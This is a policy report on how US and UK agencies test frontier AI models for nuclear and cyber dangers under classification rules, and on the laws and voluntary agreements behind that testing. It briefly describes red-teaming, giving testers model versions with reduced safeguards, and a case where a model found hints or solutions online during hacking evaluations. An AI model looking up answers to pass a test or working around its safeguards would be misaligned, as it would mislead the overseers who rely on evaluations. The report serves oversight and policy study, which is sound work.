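# Classified evaluation of frontier AI by national laboratories and security agencies

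## Who tests AI models in secret, and how government secrecy works

A classified evaluation of an AI model is a test in which the questions, correct answers, methods or results are legally protected government secrets. Governments run such tests because some of the dangers they worry about, above all AI help with nuclear weapons, depend on knowledge that only people with a security clearance may hold. In the United States, the testers work for the national laboratories, the National Security Agency and a small centre in the Commerce Department. Britain has its own institute. Nearly all the models come from private companies, most of whose staff have no clearance.

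Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, needed government help to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into harmless and worrying ones. Checking its accuracy requires knowing which nuclear facts are worrying, and that information is partly secret. When Anthropic announced the project in August 2025, it conceded that such nuclear risks are hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate (quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, supplied the missing knowledge. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators and then confirmed whether the classifier had judged a set of artificial test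 prompts correctly.

A weapons scientist could not have settled the matter by email. *Understanding Classification* (2012), a Department of Energy booklet for newly cleared staff, tells them not to comment on classified information that appears in a newspaper or on the internet. They may not even say whether it is accurate or classified, because the fact that classified information has become public is itself classified. The rule is still in the federal regulations, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of them. It makes sense because if a physicist told a friend at an AI company that nine of a model's answers were wrong but would not comment on the tenth, the friend could infer that the tenth was right.

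### What the tests measure

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and an evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or tends to do. A score means little unless one knows how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, through prompting, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation. A model that refuses a question under its normal safeguards may answer it well once the developer has loosened them. This is presumably why AI companies give government testers versions with reduced safeguards, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports.

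Officials ultimately want to know the uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 5 in 100 people could complete a task with a library and a search engine, and 12 in 100 could do so with the model as well, the uplift would be 7 percentage points. Nobody can run that trial for a nuclear weapon, so testers have to infer uplift from questions and partial tasks, and to do that they need someone who knows which parts of the work are hard.

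The results may then go into a safety case, a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, the developer might claim that releasing the model gives a hostile group no meaningful uplift towards a nuclear weapon. One way to support this claim is to show that the model does not know the difficult things, which a developer without clearances cannot reliably judge. Anyone can recognise a refusal or a vague answer, but an uncleared reader cannot tell whether a detailed, confident answer is correct or contains a mistake that would make the whole project fail. A company that grades from public textbooks may therefore count fluent nonsense as dangerous, or miss a remark whose importance only a weapons designer would see. More money or testing does not fix this, so anyone reviewing the safety case may need evidence that only the government can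 produce.

### The bodies that do the testing

The Department of Energy owns the laboratories whose staff can write realistic test questions about nuclear weapons and mark the answers. Contractors run the laboratories on its behalf. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive. Sandia, with its main site in New Mexico, engineers most of the rest of the weapon, including the systems that arm and fire it. Oak Ridge in Tennessee has expertise in uranium, isotopes and supercomputers, and Pacific Northwest in Washington State specialises in detecting nuclear material and nuclear explosions.

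The NNSA oversees the three weapons laboratories and is the agency AI companies deal with on nuclear matters. Its work with Anthropic predates the classifier and began with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made that exercise public in November 2024. The agency has also been building computing capacity for secret work. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for nuclear secrets up to the Secret level.

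The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so the AI abilities that interest it are hacking and cryptography. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. Developers may voluntarily show these models to the government before release. A critic writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it.

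The extent of the NSA's influence is harder to establish. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not identify the companies taking part. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This is hard to reconcile with the executive order, in which the president disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. VandeHei names none of the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials gave orders or the companies agreed to requests.

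The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian member of the group. Called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that has traditionally focused on measurement. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, The Decoder reports. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI is good at testing models but has to rely on other agencies for knowledge of weapons.

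Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, putting more weight on crime and national security. Britain has its own secrecy laws and classification labels, and an American clearance does not by itself give someone access to British classified information. The two countries share nuclear weapons information under a 1958 mutual defence agreement, but only through approved channels.

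### Two systems of secrecy

American secrets fall under two separate bodies of rules, and an AI test can involve both.

Restricted Data is the older and stricter category. Congress defined it in the Atomic Energy Act, whose present form dates from 1954, to cover the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. All information on those subjects is Restricted Data until the government removes it from the category, so a new fact is secret even if no official has classified it. People call such information "born secret", and this automatic secrecy is what makes a model's answers legally troublesome.

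The Department of Energy has authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, according to its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Under a regulation that CustomsMobile reprints, the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether nuclear information is Restricted Data and assigns its classification level. The director can also classify new information in a previously declassified subject, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature. Some information about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers and storage sites, is called Formerly Restricted Data but is still classified.

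National security information covers the rest: intelligence, military plans, code-breaking, weaknesses in computer systems. Here somebody has to act. The National Academies' *A Description of the Current System* draws the contrast in just those terms, an affirmative act by an official being what creates the secret. The rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009). Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials with the proper authority may classify something in the first instance. They must judge that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. The expected damage fixes the level:

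- Confidential, for damage
- Secret, for serious damage
- Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage

The Department of Energy uses the same three levels for Restricted Data.

Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal additional information that meets the standard for classification. A list of test questions with a model's scores could well qualify, even if every question came from a published book.

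Most classification is derivative, meaning that someone writes a new document containing information that is already classified and copies the old marking, or follows a guide to what is classified in that subject. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, by Lauren Harper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which the government released figures. A laboratory scientist who writes up a model's answers will usually be doing derivative classification.

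The two systems also have different rules for declassification. The official who classified a piece of national security information can declassify it, as can that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority. The information otherwise stays classified for 10 years by default and usually 25 at most, although agencies can exempt material that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction or would impair American code-breaking. Restricted Data has no time limit and stays secret until the Department of Energy decides otherwise. At working level, the department separates the authority to classify a document from the authority to declassify it, though one person may hold both. A president can rewrite the rules for national security information by executive order, but changing the basic rule for Restricted Data requires an act of Congress.

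### Clearances, need to know and the secure room

A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a certain level. Most agencies grant Secret and Top Secret clearances, while the Department of Energy grants its own, L and Q. According to ClearanceJobs, a trade site for cleared workers, the department will generally accept a recent investigation from another agency, so a final Secret clearance leads to an L and a final Top Secret to a Q. An L is enough for Secret national security information, but Secret Restricted Data requires a Q. An AI company that has staff with Secret clearances for defence contracts may therefore have nobody who can read the results of a nuclear-related test of its own model.

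Under the White House order of 2009, a person with the right clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which is a determination within the executive branch that the person requires this specific information for a lawful government function. Neither curiosity nor seniority is enough. For example, an engineer with a Q clearance who works on one weapon component has no right to browse the files on another. In AI testing, officials could show a developer's cleared employee that a model failed and still withhold the answer key. Agencies must also establish the need for access before they start the clearance process, so a company cannot easily collect clearances in case they prove useful later.

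The work then has to happen in an approved room. For the most sensitive intelligence, this is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and nuclear sites have comparable rooms under Department of Energy rules. A security official inspects the room's walls, doors, locks, alarms and defences against eavesdropping before accrediting it for a given kind of material. Visitors leave their phones outside. Any computer in the room needs its own approval and cannot simply connect to the public internet, where people normally use frontier models.

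Besides classified material, a test can also involve a developer's trade secrets and unclassified information that the government restricts. One example of restricted information is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. A person can see it without a clearance but, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the rules, needs training and an authorised purpose.

| Kind of information | Who restricts it | Who may see it | Example in AI testing |
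|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | The government, under the Atomic Energy Act or an executive order | People with the right clearance and a need to know | The correct answer to a question about weapon design |
| Controlled but unclassified | The government, under other laws and rules | People with an authorised purpose; no clearance needed | Security details of a civilian nuclear site |
| Commercially confidential | The company, through contracts and trade secret law | Whoever the company admits, on its terms | The weights of an unreleased model |
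| Public | Nobody | Anyone | A developer's published safety report |

Declassification alone does not clear a document for public release. The Department of Energy warns its staff that a declassified document may still contain sensitive material unfit for release. It also requires a separate headquarters review of any document on a classified subject that is intended for publication, even when the writer is sure it contains no secrets.

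## Why some AI tests cannot be done in public

An AI test consists of questions, reference answers, the model's outputs, a grade for each output, and an overall result. In a test about nuclear weapons, any of these can be secret, though not always for the same reason.

In a hypothetical case, textbooks describe three methods, A, B and C, of making a component, and the secret is that weapon designers use B. The reference answer "B" would reveal the secret directly. Even a question about why B needs such tight tolerances would hint at it, since nobody would bother to write questions about a method that no designer uses. Good questions also focus on the steps that designers found difficult, so a hostile weapons programme could use them as a list of problems to work on.

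Grading a model's answer can reveal classified information even if the model used only public sources. Suppose the textbooks leave open whether the answer to a question is A, B or C. The model may argue for B, but other people and other models will have argued for A or C, and a reader cannot tell who is right until a cleared scientist marks B correct.

Even an overall score can reveal the answers to a test. If the questions are public and the model is on sale, anyone can put the same questions to it, and a published score of 100% confirms that every reply is correct. With yes-or-no questions, a score of 0% is just as revealing, because the reader can reverse every reply. Scores in between reveal less, unless the testers publish several of them. If two models differ on a single yes-or-no question, the higher score shows which reply is correct. Keeping the questions secret prevents most of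 this. An adversary then learns mainly which model is worth using, which officials may still prefer to keep quiet.

Companies also keep test questions private because a model with internet access can look up published answers. In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, the success rate on professional-level hacking exercises fell from 29.6% to 17.7% once the company discarded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. A company can deal with this problem by writing new questions and keeping them private, but that is not enough in the nuclear case, where the company does not know the right answers.

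### Secret from the moment it exists

Under the wording of section 11(y) of the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is secret without any official deciding to classify it. The definition, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), covers "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", and is just as broad for nuclear material and energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act.

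Congress set no condition on who produces Restricted Data or what sources they use. The data need not have belonged to the government, or even be correct. This is the basis of the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that an undergraduate who worked out a weapon design alone would have produced Restricted Data.

Producing Restricted Data is not automatically a crime. Zhang and Henderson describe the offence as communicating, receiving or tampering with it while intending to injure the United States, or having reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. But the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law, so the government can act before publication.

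### The Progressive case

The government did this in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and put together an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, the dispute began when the editor sent the draft to the department to verify its technical passages. The magazine was in effect asking for a grade. The department asked it not to publish, and then offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, an offer that the magazine rejected, as *The H-Bomb Case* recounts. (The rewrite would have been a kind of grade too, since anyone who compared the two versions could have seen which passages the department minded.)

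The lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that, under the government's theory, officials needed to show only that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the law required. They did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked it.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and then a preliminary injunction, according to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and that the right to publish would then be worthless.

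The lawsuit itself revealed sensitive information. In an affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert swore that the article contained "a significant amount of information which is properly classified as Secret Restricted Data". A foreign weapons designer unsure whether Morland had guessed right could infer from this that he largely had.

The magazine then asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that the key concepts were already in print and "the secret is out", according to the U.S. District Court's later ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The ban stayed in force, lasting six months and nineteen days in all. The government gave up because other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

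So no higher court ever decided whether Congress can make a private person's own deductions secret, or whether such a ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. One district judge's preliminary order does not bind other judges. Warren also relied on both the definition and a finding that publication would do grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a test he took from two Supreme Court justices in an earlier case about the *New York Times*. It is unclear whether the doctrine would hold up in a case where the harm was less severe.

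### Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson think it probably can, because the definition makes no exception for machines. They see a high chance of liability for a developer whose model gives out weapons information, even if the model has only combined public sources. They also note that Warren largely assumed the publisher had "reason to believe" once he had found the article harmful. If another judge followed him, a developer that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models could hardly plead ignorance. This would create a bad incentive by penalising companies that are frank about the danger.

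The main counterargument is constitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment likely protects a language model's text when the model serves as someone's tool. It also treats classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow. But Judge Warren did allow one for a hydrogen bomb article, and courts would be much less sympathetic to a model's answer on the same subject than to a research paper.

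A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its answers. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a user can retrieve nuclear secrets from a downloadable model, some or all of its weights may have been born secret during training. A company that keeps its weights private and can filter the model's replies might have to worry only about the outputs. Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects weights at all. Developers of open-weight models therefore seem to face the greatest legal risk, and they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

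No court appears to have ruled on any of this, and Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance. The uncertainty complicates testing. An uncleared employee who gets a good answer about weapons from a model may have created a document that should not be stored on an office laptop or published in a safety report. The employee cannot tell whether this has happened, because they do not know whether the answer is good.

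### Public facts that become secret together

The White House order on national security information expressly lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts. The *Progressive* case is the closest thing to a precedent for nuclear information, because the government objected to the combination of facts. Zhang and Henderson also describe John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976. They say the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

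This matters for AI because people use models to gather scattered facts and fit them together. The hard part of a task may be picking thirty facts out of thousands, discarding the published errors and seeing how the rest connect. A tester who breaks the task into thirty factual questions and finds each of the model's answers in a library book could therefore wrongly conclude that the model adds nothing. To measure what it adds, the tester has to ask for the whole chain of reasoning, which is the output most likely to be secret, so more realistic tests are harder to run in public.

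Models that can search, calculate and carry out research for hours make the problem worse. Zhang and Henderson specifically want the government's evaluations to cover systems that could use these abilities to reconstruct nuclear secrets. It is unclear when a model's accumulated notes would become Restricted Data.

### What developers say they cannot test

OpenAI has described the limits of its own nuclear testing several times. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, listed nuclear and radiological threats among the risks it would track. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the company ran nuclear and radiological evaluations of its o1 model without classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. The card adds that a comprehensive evaluation would require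 working with the Department of Energy. OpenAI still believed that o1, with safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons, though it repeated that this judgement was limited by what it could test. The caveat is honest, but readers cannot tell from it how much the untested steps matter.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, treats nuclear and radiological ability as a topic for further research and no longer as something to measure at each major launch. A capability has to meet five conditions to stay on the main list, and one of them is that tests can closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI did not specify which condition the nuclear category failed, though measurability is an obvious candidate given the o1 card. Another may be the condition that AI has to make possible something that existing tools do not. If a model proved dangerous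 in this area, the company would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, is blunter. It states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The framework has three tiers of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the specific dangers named in the upper two are all biological or chemical, so it is unclear which tier a model would reach if it became much better at nuclear weapon design.

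OpenAI's recent system cards fit this pattern. The capability assessment in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes no nuclear test. The capability headings in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Government scientists may still have tested GPT-6.2 for nuclear knowledge and kept the results secret, and outsiders could not tell whether they had.

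Anthropic went to the government earlier, and NNSA specialists began testing its Claude 3 Sonnet model in April 2024. Axios reported that the company believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment.

### How much open tests could cover

Critics of nuclear secrecy think it extends much too far. The definition of Restricted Data has barely changed since 1946, when only the United States had the bomb and little nuclear science was public. The Department of Energy itself has called the born secret doctrine controversial, according to the encyclopedia entry *Born secret*. Phillips set out to show that if a mediocre student could design a bomb, safety had to come from guarding plutonium. Zhang and Henderson similarly ask whether governments should worry less about information and more about the later steps. OpenAI also lists access to fissile material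 and specialised equipment among the barriers. If the physical obstacles matter most, developers could learn much from open tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, how well it handles published nuclear engineering and whether it would help someone obtain controlled material.

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a classifier to stop Claude revealing nuclear secrets is moot if its training data never contained them. By the same logic, a secret test would be pointless too.

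But Morland and Phillips also started without secret information, and a model can work out more than it has memorised. Khlaaf's argument is stronger as a point about reliability. A model without access to the secret cannot check its deduction against it, and neither can its user, so the answer is less useful to them. How much less useful depends on how often such deductions are right, and someone with a security clearance has to check them to find out.

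The complaint about overclassification is harder to dismiss, because declassifying old material would let developers ask and grade more questions themselves. But no government is likely to release core weapon design information, where expert judgement of a model's answers matters most.

Open tests are also better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. A model that cannot handle the published physics will presumably fail at the secret engineering that builds on it, and similar reasoning probably lay behind OpenAI's verdict on o1. That reasoning no longer applies once models do well on every public test. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score does not establish one. This has already happened in biology, where GPT-6 Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests of how much it could help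 novices. OpenAI could not be sure what that meant in practice, so it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. It has no comparable threshold for nuclear weapons. If a model did equally well on unclassified nuclear questions, OpenAI would need scientists with security clearances to find out whether the result indicated a real danger.

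## Legal mandates and voluntary agreements for testing

A US president can order government scientists to be ready to test AI models, but such an order does not by itself require a company to hand over a model. To get the model, the government needs either a law from Congress or the company's agreement. Congress has passed no law requiring companies to submit frontier models for classified testing, so their participation has been mostly voluntary, even though agencies have had testing duties. Those duties have changed with each president and, in one case, changed again under the same president.

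### Orders to the agencies, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan AI testbeds and evaluation tools. At a minimum, the tools had to detect whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, non-proliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. This requirement was in force when NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024.

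The same order came closer to compelling companies to have their models tested than anything a president has signed since. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make companies report their largest training runs and share the results of their own safety tests. The reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 computing operations in training. However, companies did not have to give government testers access to their models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

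President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024, dividing AI testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) became the developers' main point of contact and took charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release. Its responsibilities included cyber, biological and chemical risks, but the memorandum expressly left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. The main testing deadlines fell after Biden left office.

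| Agency | Task under the 2024 memorandum | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of whether models could speed up offensive hacking | 21 February 2025 |
| Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Be able to run rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk, both classified and unclassified | 21 February 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
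| Department of Energy | Send the president a first assessment summarising its nuclear and radiological findings | 21 July 2025 |

The nuclear task was the most detailed. The NNSA's facilities had to be able to use Restricted Data in tests, and the department had to work out how to move companies' models into those facilities quickly, both technically and legally. The NNSA was supposed to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of having a model at the right classification level. The AI Safety Institute had little trouble with its task. By the end of 2024, it had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart and published the results. It is not publicly known whether the NSA and the NNSA met their deadlines.

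In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The founding members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. TRAINS has no power over companies. It is meant to connect the civilian testers, who have access to the models, with officials who can recognize dangerous answers.

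The taskforce continued under Trump. Soon after taking office, he ordered senior officials to undo Biden's measures on advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), but he left National Security Memorandum 25 formally in place for more than sixteen months. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and told it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for these risks, together with agencies that have expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats. The plan was a policy document and, unlike Biden's memorandum, set no deadlines for testing.

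### The agreements and directives of 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, announced in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CAISI has renegotiated those to suit the new administration's priorities. Five developers are now publicly known to participate, and Meta is the most obvious one missing.

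It is unclear whether the renegotiated agreements allow classified testing, as the three new ones do. The two companies that hold them have the longest record of government testing, so a narrower arrangement would be odd. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations and give feedback through TRAINS, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

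Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that went further than the one he eventually issued. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. Press reports cited by TechTarget said the draft would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows access at most 30 days before release.

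Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting several other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This is meant to let partners such as operators of critical infrastructure use the model to strengthen their defences before everyone else has it. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, an omission that the Federation of American Scientists article criticises.

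The 30-day period therefore ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still comply, although the framework drawn up under the order may specify a longer period.

The White House finished its AI framework by the deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

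The order does very little about testing models for nuclear risks. Its classified benchmark measures only cyber abilities, and the section on frontier models does not name the Department of Energy. A model that became much better at weapons physics but not much better at hacking would not cross the threshold. Such uneven progress may be unlikely in a general-purpose model, but a hacking benchmark is still a poor way to detect it.

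Three days later Trump signed a further directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. Biden's memorandum is therefore no longer in force. The new one is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, but some of it concerns testing:

- The Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, at appropriate classification levels.
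- Officials had 90 days to plan secure computing facilities, including an AI test range for national security uses.
- The Department of Energy, the NSA and others had to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting the companies' staff.

The public text does not mention the NNSA or CAISI, and it contains no duty to test commercial models for nuclear or radiological risk. Biden's memorandum included such a duty and set deadlines for it. The president also ordered a classified annex, due by 3 September, and the duty may have moved there. If it did not, the NNSA's testing presumably rests on the Department of Energy's general responsibility for nuclear secrets and non-proliferation, together with any arrangements the NNSA has made with CAISI and the developers. The NNSA can test models on that basis, but it could also stop without breaching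 any public instruction.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Six companies made further promises on 29 September 2026 in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls on each model, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The listed risks include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but the article does not mention nuclear weapons or government testing. An outside auditor without cleared staff would be no better than the developer at judging a model's answers about nuclear weapons. The accord creates no regulatory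 requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is to lead it with him (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and consult a wide range of groups, from AI companies to religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

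Trump did not state what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). By 16 October the force had started work on a 120-day deadline, which would fall in February 2027, and had told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the announcement gave it no legal power to test the laboratories' models or hold back a release. The choice of Clayton as leader may matter more for now, because it gives the White House a main coordinator on AI who oversees the intelligence agencies and routinely handles classified work.

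### What a voluntary agreement obliges each side to do

CAISI appears not to have published the agreements, so outsiders have to infer the terms from official descriptions. The developer gives the government access to a model before release and sometimes afterwards. CAISI tests the model and shares information with the company, hoping this will lead to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". The executive order adds protections for the company, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and insider risk. Insider risk is a concern because the developer is giving people outside the company access to a product worth billions, possibly without its usual safeguards.

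Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 31 March. Under the executive order, it could open the model to government testers from 1 March. If they report a serious problem on 25 March, the developer has six days to add a safeguard, retrain the model, postpone the release or decide that the testers are wrong. The order leaves that decision to the developer. It also provides for the government to share its assessments only "as appropriate", so the developer might have to decide without knowing exactly what the testers found.

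Under Trump's AI order, developers can legally decline to take part in the review, and officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Many observers doubt that the system is voluntary in practice. Conner calls it "de facto" licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery behind it. The firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, overlooking the 40-odd evaluations CAISI had already completed. TechTarget suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. These were predictions made before anyone could see the framework in operation. VandeHei's report of rejected models is stronger evidence of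 pressure, though it is hard to check.

NSPM-11 puts the government's power as a customer in writing. It directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies concern the reliability and control of the AI that the government buys, so refusing a test before release would not obviously violate them. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore, in principle, keep testing a company's models even if it had to cancel the company's other contracts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that possibility less remote.

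Nuclear secrets are a partial exception, because the Attorney General can still ask a court to stop someone who is about to disclose Restricted Data. The government could try this against a developer that insisted on releasing a model after the NNSA had found weapon design information in its answers. It would have to persuade a judge, probably in a hurry, and would risk confirming the secret, as in the *Progressive* case. An injunction is therefore a last resort, and it would not help if the developer had refused the test and nobody in government knew what the model could do.

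### Proposals to make testing compulsory

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of models that could help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. They left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a coordinating body or a new agency should be responsible. That December, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that assigned oversight to Commerce, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a couple of weeks later.

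In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Department of Energy 90 days to establish an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The bill explicitly provides for classified testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used, would have to take part and, on request, hand over material that could include code, training data and model weights. A company that released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

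The ban applies only to developers that fail to take part or withhold information, so a company could comply in full, get an alarming result and still release the model. The department would report to Congress and recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include approval of individual models. In the meantime, the government would no longer need companies' consent for access, but companies would still decide what to do with the results. This seems a defensible first step, since officials could hardly set a sensible pass mark for tests they have not yet run on most models. The computing threshold is a bigger weakness. It is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but a developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with computing power below the threshold would fall outside the law.

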